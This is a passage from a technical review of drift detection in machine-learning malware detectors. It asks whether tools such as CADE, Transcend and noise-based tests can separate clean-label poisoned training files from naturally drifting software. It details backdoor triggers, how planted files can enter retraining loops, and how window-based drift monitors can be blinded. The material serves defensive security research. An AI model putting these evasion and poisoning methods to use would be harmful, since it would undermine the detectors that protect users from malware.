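At the core of CADE is an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses a file's feature vector x into an embedding z, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from z. In the Android experiments, the encoder turned 1,340 features into seven numbers. An ordinary autoencoder ignores labels. CADE adds a contrastive term, which compares files in pairs and does use their labels. Training minimises

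E‖x − x̂‖² + λ · E[(1 − y_ij) · d_ij² + y_ij · max(0, m − d_ij)²],

where E denotes an average, x̂ is the rebuilt vector and d_ij is the distance between the embeddings of files i and j. The value of y_ij is 0 if the two files belong to the same class and 1 if they don't.

Yang and colleagues set m = 10 and λ = 0.1. Two files of the same class at a distance of 3 add 3² = 9 to the contrastive term, so training pulls them together. Two files of different classes at a distance of 7 add (10 − 7)² = 9, so training pushes them apart. Files of different classes more than 10 apart add nothing. Each class should end up as a tight group, with files from unknown classes lying away from all the groups. Cutting λ to 0.001 lowered CADE's F1 on Android malware from 0.96 to 0.89, so the contrastive term matters.

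### Scoring a file

CADE averages the embeddings of each class i to get its centre, then measures how far each of the class's training files lies from that centre. Let d̃_i be the median of these distances. Some classes are more spread out than others, so CADE also calculates the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD_i = b · median |d_i(j) − d̃_i|, with b = 1.4826.

Here d_i(j) is the distance of training file j from the centre. The constant b puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation when the distances follow a bell curve. A new file at distance d_i from the centre of class i then gets the score

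A_i = |d_i − d̃_i| / MAD_i.

CADE keeps the smallest score over all classes and flags the file if it exceeds 3.5.

Suppose the encoder places the shop app from the Transcend example 0.62 from the centre of the benign class. The benign training files have a median distance of 0.40 from that centre and a MAD of 0.05, including the factor b. The app's score for the benign class is (0.62 − 0.40) / 0.05, or 4.4. If its score for the malware class is higher, 4.4 is the smaller of the two, and CADE flags the app.

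Later descriptions simplify this. *DREAM* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes CADE's score as the distance to the nearest class centre. CADE uses that distance to rank flagged files, so that analysts see the most distant ones first, but it doesn't use the plain distance to decide which files to flag. In a more spread-out class with a median distance of 1.50 and a MAD of 0.40, a file 2.00 from the centre scores only 1.25, which is too low to be flagged, although the file is much further from its centre than the shop app is from its own.

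Because the score uses an absolute value, CADE also flags apps that are unusually close to the centre. A benign app only 0.20 from the centre scores 4.0 and is flagged. Near-identical copies of one very ordinary program could be flagged this way, whether an attacker or an honest developer made them, but they would be at the bottom of the ranked list.

### What the held-out families test

Yang and colleagues used 3,317 malicious Android apps from eight families. In each run they trained on older apps from seven families, then checked whether CADE ranked apps from the missing family above newer apps from the other seven. They did the same with three kinds of network attack. The table gives averages over the runs.

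| Method | Android: F1 | Android: files inspected per drifting file | Network attacks: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CADE | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Transcend | 0.80 | 1.29 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.72 | 1.48 | 0.74 |

These scores overstate how well all three methods would work in practice, because each is the best F1 anywhere along the ranked list, and a real analyst wouldn't know where to stop. The comparison may also be unfair to Transcend, because its nonconformity measure in these tests was the classifier's output probability, which the same paper argues is misleading for unseen families.

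CADE's results varied more in a test on Windows malware from the security company Blue Hexagon. Yang and colleagues trained on the 5, 10 or 15 largest families and tested on the following month's files, which included at least 155 unseen families. CADE's F1 fell from 0.97 with 5 known families to 0.87 with 15, mainly because some new files from known families had drifted further than files from unseen ones. These counted as false positives because the test defined drift as belonging to an unseen family, though an analyst would probably have wanted to see them.

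Holding out whole families makes it clear which samples count as drift, but new classes are then the only cause of drift tested. The Android family test contained no benign apps, so it can't show whether CADE would detect a payment library spreading among shopping apps. None of the tests included planted files. Yang and colleagues state that CADE assumes training data without mislabelled or poisoned files, so an auditor would have to train it on files from before the suspect batch.

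One brief experiment came closer to the vendor's situation. A classifier trained to separate malware from benign apps in the Drebin collection had an F1 of 0.70 on the slightly newer Marvin apps. Retraining with 100 labelled Marvin apps selected by CADE raised the F1 to 0.91, while retraining with 100 selected by Transcend raised it to 0.71. Barbero and colleagues' objection that joining these two collections makes drift artificially easy to detect applies here too.

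He and colleagues got a much weaker result with 4,410 malicious and 43,641 benign apps from 2015 to 2020. They tested whether drift scores were higher for files the classifier got wrong. CADE's average AUC was 0.645, against 0.647 for the classifier's own probabilities, and in 2020 it fell to 0.487, slightly worse than guessing. They were promoting a rival system, but the result is plausible because CADE learns how files differ from one another and does not use the classifier whose errors it is supposed to predict.

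### Which features make a file drift

To explain a flagged file, CADE compares it with a reference, which is the training file closest to the centre of the nearest class. It looks for a small set of features that would bring the flagged file close to the centre if they took the reference's values. Features with the same value in both files drop out immediately. For the others, CADE learns the probability that each belongs in the set by minimising

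E‖ẑ − c‖ + λ₁ · R,

where ẑ is the embedding of the altered file, c is the centre, and R is a penalty that grows with the number of features in the set.

Suppose the reference for the shop app is a benign app that uses Wi-Fi but not telephony or PayService. CADE excludes Wi-Fi because both apps use it. Removing PayService reduces the shop app's distance from 0.62 to 0.41, and removing telephony as well brings it no closer. The penalty favours the smaller set, so CADE lists only PayService.

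Yang and colleagues tested CADE's explanations on FakeDoc, one of the held-out Android families. CADE listed an average of about 45 of the 1,340 features per app. Replacing the listed features cut the average distance to the nearest centre from 5.36 to 0.07 and brought 98% of the apps back within the range of a known class. Replacing the same number of random features achieved nothing. On the network data, replacing the listed features cut the distance by 80% but brought only 1.4% of the records back within range.

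In one case study, CADE listed 42 features for a FakeDoc app, which contained 27 of them. Many of the listed features concerned reading, writing and sending text messages, and outside reports confirm that FakeDoc makes money by subscribing victims to premium services. The list also included permission to disable the screen lock and the address of an advertising network. Analysts could use such lists to recognise the family sooner, or to group flagged files with similar lists and inspect a few from each group.

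CADE's explanation was less helpful for Tinba, a Windows trojan that steals banking data. Its nearest known family was Wabot, and CADE picked out 45 features. Yang and colleagues highlight a compiler option that lets a program use more than 2 gigabytes of memory addresses, the packer UPX, and an import from a Windows encryption library. The compiler option and the packer relate to how the file was built, not to stealing banking data. Tinba is ordinary malware that nobody planted in the training data, but much of its explanation looks like what an auditor would expect from a trigger.

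An explanation can also miss the relevant feature. Before training, Yang and colleagues removed features with a variance below 0.003, and they also excluded features that first appeared in the test files. A yes/no feature found in a share p of files has variance p(1 − p), so the cutoff removes features found in fewer than about 0.3% of files. A rare or new string could therefore be the trigger without appearing in any explanation.

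The lists also explain CADE's distance rather than the detector's verdict. He and colleagues scored explanations in two ways. On the share of the distance that the listed features accounted for, CADE and their own method tied at 0.974. They preferred the second measure, the share of training files that looked at least as drifted as the altered file, according to a score that takes the classifier into account. On that measure, CADE got 0.173, their method got 0.331, and a standard method for explaining neural networks got 0.228. In the audit of version 8, PayService could therefore fully explain an app's CADE distance without being the reason that the new version misses malware.

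### Behaviours, rules and decision boundaries

Permissions and component names can be hard to interpret, so DREAM, a system by He and colleagues, links some positions of the embedding each to one of ten malicious behaviours, such as stealing private data, remote control or ransom. The labels for these behaviours come from threat reports on whole families. DREAM also checks whether the classifier gives similar outputs for a file and its rebuilt version, on the assumption that rebuilding a file without drift should change the output little.

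In tests that held out one family at a time, DREAM's average AUC was about 16% higher than CADE's on the Drebin apps and 8% higher on newer ones. CADE did about as well as DREAM with Drebin's yes/no features but much worse with some more complex ones. DREAM also lets analysts correct the behaviours it lists as well as the family label, which saved work. With Drebin's features and apps, the updated classifier reached 90% accuracy with 20 labelled apps, compared with 100 when analysts corrected only the labels.

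If the feature list includes PayService but no behaviour has changed, an auditor could infer that the change is more likely to concern how the app was built than what it does. But DREAM's behaviours are all malicious, and files planted in a clean-label attack are harmless, so there may be no behaviour to report for them. The behaviour labels are also assigned to families, so they provide little information about one odd file within a family.

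Two studies from 2026 compare decision rules instead of files. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (Jurečková and Jureček, 2026) uses an algorithm that learns short if-then rules for recognising a family. The study runs two sets of rules over the same files and measures the distance between them as the share of files on which they disagree. For example, 80 disagreements in 1,000 files give a distance of 0.08. An analyst can read the rules to see which features changed. The method was right in 92.08% of 480 trials on six Windows families.

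The changed files in this experiment came from MAB-Malware, an automated tool that alters malicious files until a classifier labels them harmless. Its changes include appending benign data and renaming file sections. The study therefore treats deliberate alteration as a family's evolution. The method detected the altered files, but this result does not show whether it could tell deliberate from natural change. The method's threshold was halfway between the average distances for unaltered and altered files, and a vendor would need examples of the change in advance to set it that way.

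*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* studies natural change over time. It trains small decision trees on two-month windows of files and turns them into rules. To measure a feature's importance, it calculates the share of each rule's conditions that use the feature and adds up these shares across all rules. The study then compares the importance of all features between neighbouring windows and tests whether the result correlates with the change in accuracy in the next window. The average correlation was 0.419 for trees that distinguish one malware family from another. For Transcendent's rejection rate, it was 0.230 when using one calibration set and −0.079 when using the ten-part vote.

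Transcendent did better on some pairs of families, for example 0.854 against 0.361 for Wacatac and Expiro, so the results don't clearly favor rules. The signs of the correlations are also puzzling, because the comparison treats a positive correlation as good for both measures. The rule measure appears to be a similarity, which should fall as files drift, while a rejection rate should rise. For trees that distinguish malware from benign files, which is the vendor's task, the strongest average correlation was only −0.224. One measure's correlation with accuracy changes was 0.8 for one family and −0.85 for another.

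Tripathi, Gomes and Botacin take a different approach in *Towards Explainable Drift Detection and Early Retrain in ML-based Malware Detection Pipelines*. They monitor errors in the detector as a whole and in each class, and train an extra model per class to recognise the files that the detector already handles well. They then use the combination of alarms to distinguish a misplaced boundary between malware and benign files from a real change in either class.

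| Alarm for the whole detector | Alarm for one class | Alarm from that class's extra model | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | False alarm |
| Yes | Yes | No | Misplaced boundary |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The class has changed and is causing errors |
| No | No | Yes | The class has begun to change |

More than 5,000 runs on Drebin produced no combination of alarms that had been ruled out in advance, and tests on the larger AndroZoo collection gave the same result. This shows that the alarms are consistent with one another, but doesn't prove that the explanations are right. Better evidence comes from experiments in which giving the detector less training data led to more misplaced boundaries, as the theory predicts. The study assumes that correct labels arrive immediately and never change.

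In the payment example, version 7 correctly labels the 500 shop apps benign, so no alarm based on errors would go off. The extra model for benign apps might react, since these apps score close to the threshold. Tripathi and colleagues would then recommend retraining early, which is good advice if real shops made the apps but helps the attacker if they didn't.

### From a feature to a cause

Some explanations can reasonably be read as signs of poisoning. A trigger has to fit into both harmless files and the malware it will protect without breaking either, so it will often be unrelated to what a program does. It will also appear in programs that otherwise have little in common. If a few such features explain most of a batch's drift, an auditor should look more closely.

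Ordinary software development routinely produces the same pattern. Popular packers and payment libraries did so in the earlier examples, and a new compiler version changes the default settings of every program built with it. The study of decision-tree rules follows Singh and colleagues in treating such compiler and library changes as a separate kind of malware evolution, caused by the environment malware authors work in.

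Platform owners can cause such changes too. Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier work that found that permission to send text messages had become rarer in Android malware. This happened because the app store no longer accepted apps with that permission. The features showed what had changed, but explaining why required knowing the store's rules.

Checking which features appear together might help when an attacker adds only a payment library's component name, because the real library usually brings other features too, such as its own addresses and system calls. The check would find nothing wrong in the payment example, where the attacker used the real library.

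The pattern by itself is weak evidence of poisoning. As an invented example, suppose that one monthly batch in 100 contains planted files, and that 80% of those batches and 20% of clean ones produce such an explanation. Among 10,000 batches, 80 poisoned and 1,980 clean ones would show the pattern, so a batch that shows it has about a 4% chance of being poisoned. If the auditor can recognise common packers, compilers and libraries, perhaps only 2% of clean batches remain suspicious, and the chance rises to about 29%. That assumes the attacker didn't use one of those common products as the trigger.

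The absence of the pattern also proves little, because CADE explains only the files it flags, and a planted file that fits its class well gets no explanation. The trigger in the Jigsaw Puzzle backdoor was designed to work only alongside features that one malware family already shared, so a list of individual features could miss the combination.

None of these studies tested whether explanations can separate planted files from naturally changed ones. The closest work concerns malware altered to evade a detector. *Detecting Adversarial Malware Examples as Concept Drift* (2021), a bachelor's thesis notice from the German security institute KASTEL, describes a test of how well CADE flags such files. Research cited by He and colleagues found that an existing drift detector unexpectedly caught them. Both sources treat deliberate alteration as something a drift detector may pick up along with natural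 change. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* argues that vendors should retrain only on drifted files and discard adversarial ones, which requires a way to tell them apart.

Researchers could measure this directly by taking old batches with well-understood natural changes, adding planted files to some of them, and giving the explanations to analysts who don't know which batches contain planted files. The experiment would need many natural changes as well as many triggers. Otherwise, analysts who had seen UPX only in clean batches could score well by recognising UPX.

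## Do drift detectors stop poisoned files or let them into training?

If a vendor discarded every file that its drift detector flagged, the next version of its malware detector would never learn about new software. Many research systems therefore send flagged files to analysts and then train on them. As a result, an unusual but harmless planted file can get into the training data because the drift detector flagged it.

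### How an alarm admits a file

Chen and colleagues tested active learning in which analysts labelled 50, 100, 200 or 400 apps a month, depending on the experiment. Apps that the selection rule did not choose never entered training.

One study's rule for selecting apps to label picks those whose predicted label conflicts with the labels of similar training files. The study also tested other rules with a linear classifier and 200 labels a month. Between 2013 and 2018, the classifier missed 21.7% of malware when apps were selected by CADE's drift score, and 14.1% when the rule picked the apps it was least certain about. Any of these rules could pick a planted app that stands out from known software.

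Labelling doesn't keep out a planted file that really is harmless. Chen and colleagues used VirusTotal verdicts in place of real analysts, and a clean-label file passes that check by definition. Severi and colleagues added triggers to harmless, working Windows programs, ran them in a sandbox and scanned them with two antivirus products. None of the successfully altered programs lost its benign label.

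The loop can even make planted files more common in training than they were among the incoming files. Suppose the vendor sends the 400 apps with the lowest Transcend credibility to analysts in the month when the 500 payment apps arrive alongside 9,000 ordinary benign apps. Leaving out malware for simplicity, if each payment app has a credibility of 0.03, about 270 ordinary apps score lower. Payment apps take about 120 of the remaining 130 places, so they make up 5% of the month's apps but 30% of the newly labelled ones. If the vendor sent only 200 apps, analysts would receive no payment apps.

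If real shops made the apps, the retraining loop has worked as intended, because it has quickly trained the detector on a new kind of software. An analyst might find 120 similar apps suspicious, but would still have to work out, like the auditor, whether real shops made them.

### Retraining without analysts

Self-training replaces the analyst with the model's own predictions. In *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), the current model predicts a label for every new file each month. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, the file enters training with the predicted label.

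The method sets separate thresholds for benign files and malware. On one Android collection, the best starting values were 0.96 to 0.98 for benign files and 0.63 to 0.70 for malware. The benign threshold is set higher because malware authors try to make their files look harmless, while ordinary developers have no reason to make theirs look malicious. Each month, the method moves each threshold τ towards the average confidence μ for its class, giving a new threshold of λμ + (1 − λ)τ. For example, with τ = 0.70, μ = 0.60 and λ = 0.5, the malware threshold drops to 0.65, so more drifted malware can enter training.

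Self-training admits files that look familiar to the detector, so it lets in different planted files than a loop based on drift scores does. Suppose version 7 computes its confidence as 1 / (1 + e^(−10d)), where d is the distance between a file's score and the malware threshold. The payment app with a score of 0.8 gets a confidence of 0.88 and stays out. A payment app without telephony scores 0.5, gets a confidence of 0.99, and enters training as benign. Transcend would have flagged the first app but not the second.

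Self-training helps against natural drift. On Android apps from 2020 and 2021, it raised the F1 of a classifier made of decision trees from 44.9% to 57.1%. Labels from analysts helped much more: 50 a month raised F1 to 81.3%, and adding self-training brought it to 81.7%. On an older Android collection, self-training cut the share of malware that the same kind of classifier missed from 42.7% to 22.2%, but raised the false alarm rate from 1.0% to 2.3%.

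Alam and colleagues did not test poisoning and describe defending against it as an open problem. They warn that planted files could make the model reinforce its own mistakes. In the example, premium-SMS malware that uses SEND_SMS and PayService but not telephony scores exactly 1.0 under version 7, which is a confidence of 0.50, so the app stays out of training. Under version 8 it scores 0.5, which is a confidence of 0.99 that it is benign, so it is added to the training data with that label. The clean-label attack has then produced a wrong label, even though the attacker did not interfere with the labelling.

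### Attacking the classifier and the drift detector together

If analysts examine the most drifted files, malware has to get past the classifier and also avoid being selected for review. Yang and colleagues used two datasets to measure how often a backdoor achieves both.

| Collection | Training files | New files |
|---|---|---|
| BODMAS (Windows) | 4,741 malicious and 17,565 benign, up to September 2019 | 6,212, from November 2019 |
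| AndroZoo (Android) | 4,542 malicious and 40,947 benign, from 2019 | 4,103, from February 2020 |

A one-month gap separated the two sets to give the vendor time to retrain. The classifier was a small neural network, with either CADE or Transcendent as the drift detector. In most experiments, analysts examined the 500 most drifted new files, which would take one analyst about six days at 80 files a day.

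The attacker knew which features the vendor used and had 10% of the benign training files and 10% of the malicious ones, but could not see the vendor's models. The attack was a clean-label backdoor. On Windows, the trigger could change only 17 of 2,381 features, so that programs would keep working. On Android, it could add up to 500 of 16,978 features. An attack on a malicious file succeeded if the classifier labelled it benign and at least 500 of the new files had stronger drift scores than it did. Yang and colleagues repeated each attack 30 times and averaged the results.

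The next table shows how often malware with the trigger got past the classifier alone. The ranges cover three substitute models that the attacker could use to design the trigger.

| Collection and trigger | No planted files | Planted files in training |
|---|---|---|
| BODMAS, smallest trigger | 78–79% | 74–86% |
| BODMAS, largest trigger | 96–100% | 91–100% |
| AndroZoo, 50 features | 71–72% | 87–88% |
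| AndroZoo, 500 features | 95–99% | over 99% |

With the largest triggers, the attack nearly always worked against the classifier alone. On BODMAS, it succeeded 87% to 100% of the time with 100 planted files. But the same patterns fooled a clean classifier almost as often, so the planted files contributed little. They made a clear difference only with the smaller Android trigger, where they raised the success rate by about 15 percentage points.

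A regression test would show few negative flips here, as it would with an inherited backdoor, so an auditor who suspects a trigger should also check whether the old version misses files that carry it.

### Why more planted files can weaken the attack

When Yang and colleagues added CADE, or a version of Transcendent built on the same kind of autoencoder, planting more poisoned files sometimes lowered the attack's success rate against the two models together. They show these rates in graphs without exact figures. They attribute the drop to the autoencoder's limited capacity.

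CADE's autoencoder has to rebuild each training file from its embedding. Two files with the same embedding would be rebuilt identically, so different files need different embeddings. Training also pulls benign files towards one centre. A few planted files can fit near that centre, but when there are many, the autoencoder needs more space to tell them apart and learns to place files with the trigger further out. Malware with the trigger then also lands further out and is more likely to reach the analysts.

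Measured distances support this. With an embedding of eight numbers on BODMAS, the average distance from the benign centre to files with the trigger rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of planted files grew from 100 to 1,000. With 128 numbers, it barely changed, going from 0.63 to 0.59. The Android files have far more features, and even the larger autoencoder seems to have been too small for them. The distance rose from 1.72 to 2.39 as the number of planted files grew from 500 to 4,000.

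These figures are for triggers the attacker designed on a substitute autoencoder. When the attacker used a substitute classifier instead, the distances mostly stayed level or fell. The explanation also implies that the effect should be absent when Transcendent uses the classifier's own last layer, because a classifier never has to rebuild its input. In their tests on BODMAS without planted files, this version was much easier to evade than the one built on an autoencoder.

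CADE and Transcendent can also give different results for the same file. CADE treats a file far from the benign centre as drifted, but if the file is also far from the boundary with malware, Transcendent can treat the benign verdict as secure. A vendor that has the resources to run both therefore has a good reason to do so.

A vendor couldn't rely on the crowding effect as a defence, because the backdoor already worked well against the classifier with few planted files. The effect also probably doesn't reveal who made the files, since hundreds of real shop apps would take up space in the embedding too. Yang and colleagues didn't test natural files, however.

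Their experiments also simplify the retraining loop. Every file they added to training was planted, whereas in practice ordinary drifted files would compete for the same places. They assumed that the planted files would rank highly enough for the vendor to add them. Their largest Android attack added 4,000 planted files, although the month they used for selection had only 4,103 files and analysts could examine 500. Most importantly, they measured attack success without any natural change to compare against, so the results can't show whether planted files get different drift scores from equally unusual files that weren't planted.

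### Discarding unusual files

A vendor could remove unusual files instead of training on them. Severi and colleagues tested this in early work on backdoors in malware detectors. They planted 6,000 harmless files, 1% of a Windows training set, and then tried to find them by running Isolation Forest on the 32 most important features. Isolation Forest looks for outliers by checking how easily random splits separate a file from the rest. The table gives results for a LightGBM classifier.

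| Trigger values | Triggered malware caught after attack | Caught after removal and retraining | Planted files removed | Other benign files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare among benign files | 59% | 99% | 6,000 of 6,000 | 11,184 |
| Typical of benign files | 83% | 84% | 204 of 6,000 | 8,927 |

The method worked perfectly on rare values and failed on typical ones, although the typical values also made a weaker backdoor. The training set had about 300,000 benign files, so in the failed case the method removed about 3% of both the planted files and the others, no better than removing files at random.

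Both alternatives were more wasteful. One, a clustering method, discarded more than 90,000 benign files in every test, nearly a third of the total or more. Isolation Forest needed the reduced list of features, and on the full list it found only about 1% of the planted files.

Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, studied this trade-off by changing the values of the trigger's features while keeping the features fixed. They counted an attack as successful only if a clean detector caught malware containing the trigger and the poisoned detector missed it. This measures a backdoor better than Yang and colleagues' metric because it excludes patterns that also fool a clean detector.

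The strongest attacks using rare values succeeded against 98% of malware in EMBER's 2018 data and 99% in a Windows subset of the 2024 data, but Isolation Forest caught all the planted files in both. The strongest attacks using values that often occur together in harmless files succeeded against 79% and 99%, and Isolation Forest caught only 1% and 10% of the planted files. The 79% is a rough figure because it averages three runs with a standard deviation of 19 points. Accuracy on ordinary files stayed between 97.6% and 98.9% in all these tests, which a release test would probably accept.

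The attacks were much weaker when Utomo and colleagues altered randomly chosen harmless files, succeeding against at most 18% of malware in the 2024 data, whatever values they chose. They changed only feature vectors, without building working programs, and tested only LightGBM.

Neither study examined how Isolation Forest affects legitimate new software. A component that developers have just adopted is rare at first, so a filter for rare values might well remove the first shop apps with PayService. The vendor would then be slower to learn that the library is harmless. A planted file with typical values would still get through.

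### Evasive malware in monthly retraining

The loop also admits malware altered to evade the current detector. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tested how this affects Android detectors over time. They trained on Google Play apps from 2021 and updated each detector monthly with 400 newly labelled apps, mostly those the detector was least certain about. Their results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

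The simulated attacker added code from harmless apps to malware until the detector labelled the malware benign. In one experiment, the altered apps never entered training. In another, they replaced the originals among the new apps, so analysts could pick them and correctly label them as malware. Evasion in the table is the share of malware that the detector would have caught unaltered but missed after the changes.

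| Detector | Evasion, altered apps kept out of training | Evasion, altered apps in the loop | F1, no attack | F1, altered apps in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 100% | 100% | 30.5% | 0.0% |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 100% | 83% | 38.1% | 7.2% |
| DRMD | 100% | 26% | 43.6% | 32.3% |
| MalSets | 0% | 0% | 38.4% | 38.4% |

For DRMD, letting the attacker's files into training was clearly better than keeping them out, because the detector learned to recognise many of the altered apps. Drebin learned nothing useful from them. In another test, the attacker kept altering each app until the detector was also too certain about it to put it on the analysts' list. Evasion of Chen and colleagues' method rose to 91%, but evasion of DRMD fell to 21%, so avoiding the analysts didn't always help the attacker.

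An auditor who found a large shift after a month of such apps could easily mistake it for deliberate poisoning, even if the apps' makers were targeting only the current detector.

MalSets, the detector that Herzog and colleagues designed, is monotone, meaning that adding features to a file can never lower the file's malware score. This makes it immune to the attack in the table, but when nobody attacks it, its F1 is lower than the 48.1% that the same design reached without this restriction.

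They didn't test planted training files, but the restriction holds whatever files the detector learns from. A backdoor whose trigger only adds features therefore can't turn malware that a monotone detector catches into malware that it misses. Poisoning could still keep useful evidence from counting toward the score. In the payment example, it could lower the weight of PayService in a monotone version 8 to 0 but no further. The premium-SMS app would then score 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 with or without PayService. The detector would still miss it, but adding PayService wouldn't help the app's author. The guarantee doesn't cover triggers that overwrite a measured quantity, as some on Windows do.

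### Drift without an alarm

Many drift detectors compare two windows of data, such as this month's files and last month's, instead of scoring files one by one. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that some changes escape such a comparison no matter how much data it has. If the detector's test can recognise any difference between two distributions, whether a change escapes depends only on which windows the detector compares.

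A detector that compares two adjacent windows of equal length misses any pattern that repeats once per window. Suppose 500 payment apps, 5% of the month's total, arrive in the first week of every month and none arrive later. A month-to-month comparison shows no change, but a weekly comparison would show their share falling from about a fifth in the first week to zero in the second.

Hinder and colleagues ran 500 trials on artificial streams of 1,000 points. When a stream repeated in step with the detector's windows, the lowest p-value in a trial was usually between 0.27 and 0.39, whereas a detected drift would have given a value near 0. Comparing the same stream with a fixed reference of 150 points gave 0.00. Using several detectors with different windows therefore helps, because a change goes undetected only if all of them miss it.

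By contrast, a detector whose reference window keeps growing should, in theory, miss only changes that happened before monitoring began, such as the arrival of planted files in the vendor's first archive.

Blind spots can be useful if the vendor knows in advance which changes to ignore. In a water supply network, Hinder and colleagues used one-week windows so that the detector would ignore differences between weekdays and weekends, and it mainly detected a leak. Software rarely changes on a regular schedule, so a malware vendor would find it harder to choose windows this way.

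The proof doesn't apply directly to Transcend or CADE, which score individual files. But a vendor who tracks changes in the monthly number of alarms is also comparing windows. If planted files were already causing 50 alarms a month before the vendor started counting, and still are, the number will look stable.

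## Which tests are built to separate poisoned files from drifted ones?

Transcend and CADE look for unfamiliar files, but a planted file can be just as unfamiliar as a natural new one. A few researchers have designed methods to try to separate the two. One method adds noise to a file and tracks the detector's score, and another reduces the weight a drift detector gives to suspect data. An auditor can also change the training set and see how the detector changes. Each method relies on an assumption about natural or planted files, as expected from the mixture argument.

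### Adding noise to a file

In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues (2024) assume that noise can easily change a verdict produced by a backdoor. Malware with a trigger passes as benign only because of the trigger, so noise that damages the trigger should flip the verdict. A drifted file's verdict doesn't depend on a trigger, so its score should change less, and the score of a file that resembles the training data should change least.

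Their procedure for one file has four steps:

1. Rank the features by importance, using the SHAP method.
2. Replace the M most important features with the values of a randomly chosen training file, and record the detector's raw malware score, or logit.
3. Repeat this many times for each M and average the logits.
4. Calculate the change at each M as |(mean at M − mean at 0) / mean at 0| × 100.

If a file's logit is −4.0 without noise and averages 5.0 with 100 features replaced, the change is 9.0 / 4.0, or 225%. M has to be large enough to damage the trigger, but too much noise also changes the scores of ordinary files.

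Yudin and colleagues first tried this on network traffic from four harmless applications and four botnets, networks of infected computers under a criminal's control. They turned the bytes of each session into a small greyscale picture and trained an image classifier on the pictures. They put 100-byte triggers into 5% of the harmless training sessions, using Severi and colleagues' clean-label methods. To imitate drift, they left one application or botnet out of training. They kept only the eight of twelve models whose backdoors worked more than 75% of the time, so the results don't cover weak backdoors.

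With Gmail left out of training and 100 features replaced, the average change was, as expected, largest for triggered traffic (about 225%), followed by Gmail (about 150%) and familiar traffic (25% to 75%). But the best cut-off for detecting triggered traffic was about 140% to 160%, and Gmail's average falls in that range. At this noise level, the cut-off would probably flag many harmless Gmail sessions.

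When the botnet Tinba was left out, triggered traffic still changed most, but Tinba traffic changed no more than familiar traffic did. Yudin and colleagues suspect this is because Tinba sessions are scattered among the other kinds of traffic, whereas Gmail sessions form a separate group. A small change therefore doesn't show that a file is familiar, and the auditor still needs a drift detector to check that.

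The second experiment used 152,188 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, with 10,000 of Drebin's features. The triggers had 30 features, and the backdoors worked 59% to 73% of the time. The drifted files were malware from very small families that were not in the training data, and the detector did little better than guessing on them. Triggered apps again changed most, followed by drifted apps and then ordinary apps.

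The network traffic experiment replaced values with noise from malicious sessions, while the Android experiment used noise from benign apps because all the drifted apps were malware. An auditor with a batch of new files wouldn't know in advance which source to use and would have to try both. Both experiments also created drift by leaving out whole classes or families, so neither tested gradual changes in familiar software.

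Yudin and colleagues compared their method with two others, including DUBIOUS, an earlier detector by two of the same researchers. DUBIOUS also adds noise, and flags files whose response to the noise differs from that of known clean files. It caught 96% of triggered network traffic but raised many false alarms, for an error rate of 32%. On the Gmail traffic left out of training, the error rate was 72%. A noise test designed only to find triggers can therefore fail badly under drift.

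The other comparison was with CADE on the Android data. CADE's embeddings of drifted and triggered apps were spread over the whole space, so a distance cut-off couldn't separate them. This evidence is weaker because it is a plot of the embeddings without detection rates, and because CADE wasn't designed to tell the two apart.

### What a noise test can show about version 8

Yudin and colleagues call their results preliminary, though they consider the signal strong. The test needs a model that already contains the backdoor, because otherwise the noise has nothing to disrupt. The auditor should therefore run it on version 8, but compute drift scores with version 7 and a frozen reference.

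Even on version 8, the test is designed to catch malware that uses the trigger. It probably can't pick out the planted files, which are harmless with or without the trigger. The shop app with telephony, Wi-Fi and PayService scores 0.3 under version 8 and would score 0.4 without PayService, both far below the threshold of 1.0. So the test might help with the 60 missed apps, but not with the 500 apps in the training batch.

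It might not work well on the 60 apps either. The premium-SMS app scores 0.8 under version 8, and removing PayService raises this only to 0.9. The verdict doesn't flip because the 500 apps mainly stopped PayService from counting as evidence of malware. Yudin and colleagues' triggers instead made the detector misclassify malware that it would otherwise have caught.

Percentage changes can also mislead, because they tend to be large for files near the boundary between the classes, and drifted files are often near it. A file whose logit goes from −0.5 to 1.0 has changed by 300%, although it has moved only a sixth as far as the triggered file that went from −4.0 to 5.0. An auditor should look at the absolute change too.

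Natural changes can also make a verdict depend on very few features. When Chow and colleagues retrained a classifier on the Android family Dnotua, the classifier came to rely heavily on one common web address. Replacing that single feature would greatly change a Dnotua app's score. A large change in score under noise shows that the verdict rests on a few features, but it doesn't show why the detector learned to rely on them.

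Finally, the triggers in the experiments may make the test look better than it is. Two of the three attack methods build the trigger from the features with the highest SHAP importance, and the noise also replaces the features that rank highest on that measure. A trigger in other features might be harder to disrupt, although training on planted files would probably make those features more important. Yudin and colleagues mention Jigsaw Puzzle, whose trigger works only for one malware family, but didn't test their method against it.

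### A drift detector that discounts suspect data

Korycki and Krawczyk tried to build a drift detector that follows natural drift and resists planted data. They assume that natural drift becomes more visible as the data stream continues, while an attacker's data usually make up a small share of the stream and may appear intermittently.

They distinguish two types of attack. An attacker can plant single instances with flipped labels or altered features. These can slow down or exaggerate the classifier's adaptation to a real change, but don't cause false drift alarms. An attacker can also plant a whole concept, a group of examples that form a coherent pattern, as the 500 payment apps would. Outlier filters miss such a group, and it can cause false alarms as well as disrupt adaptation.

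Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns to rebuild its input. One layer holds an example's features, another holds its label, and a hidden layer connects them. The network computes a reconstruction error for each example:

R = √[Σ (x_i − x̃_i)² + Σ (y_k − ỹ_k)²],

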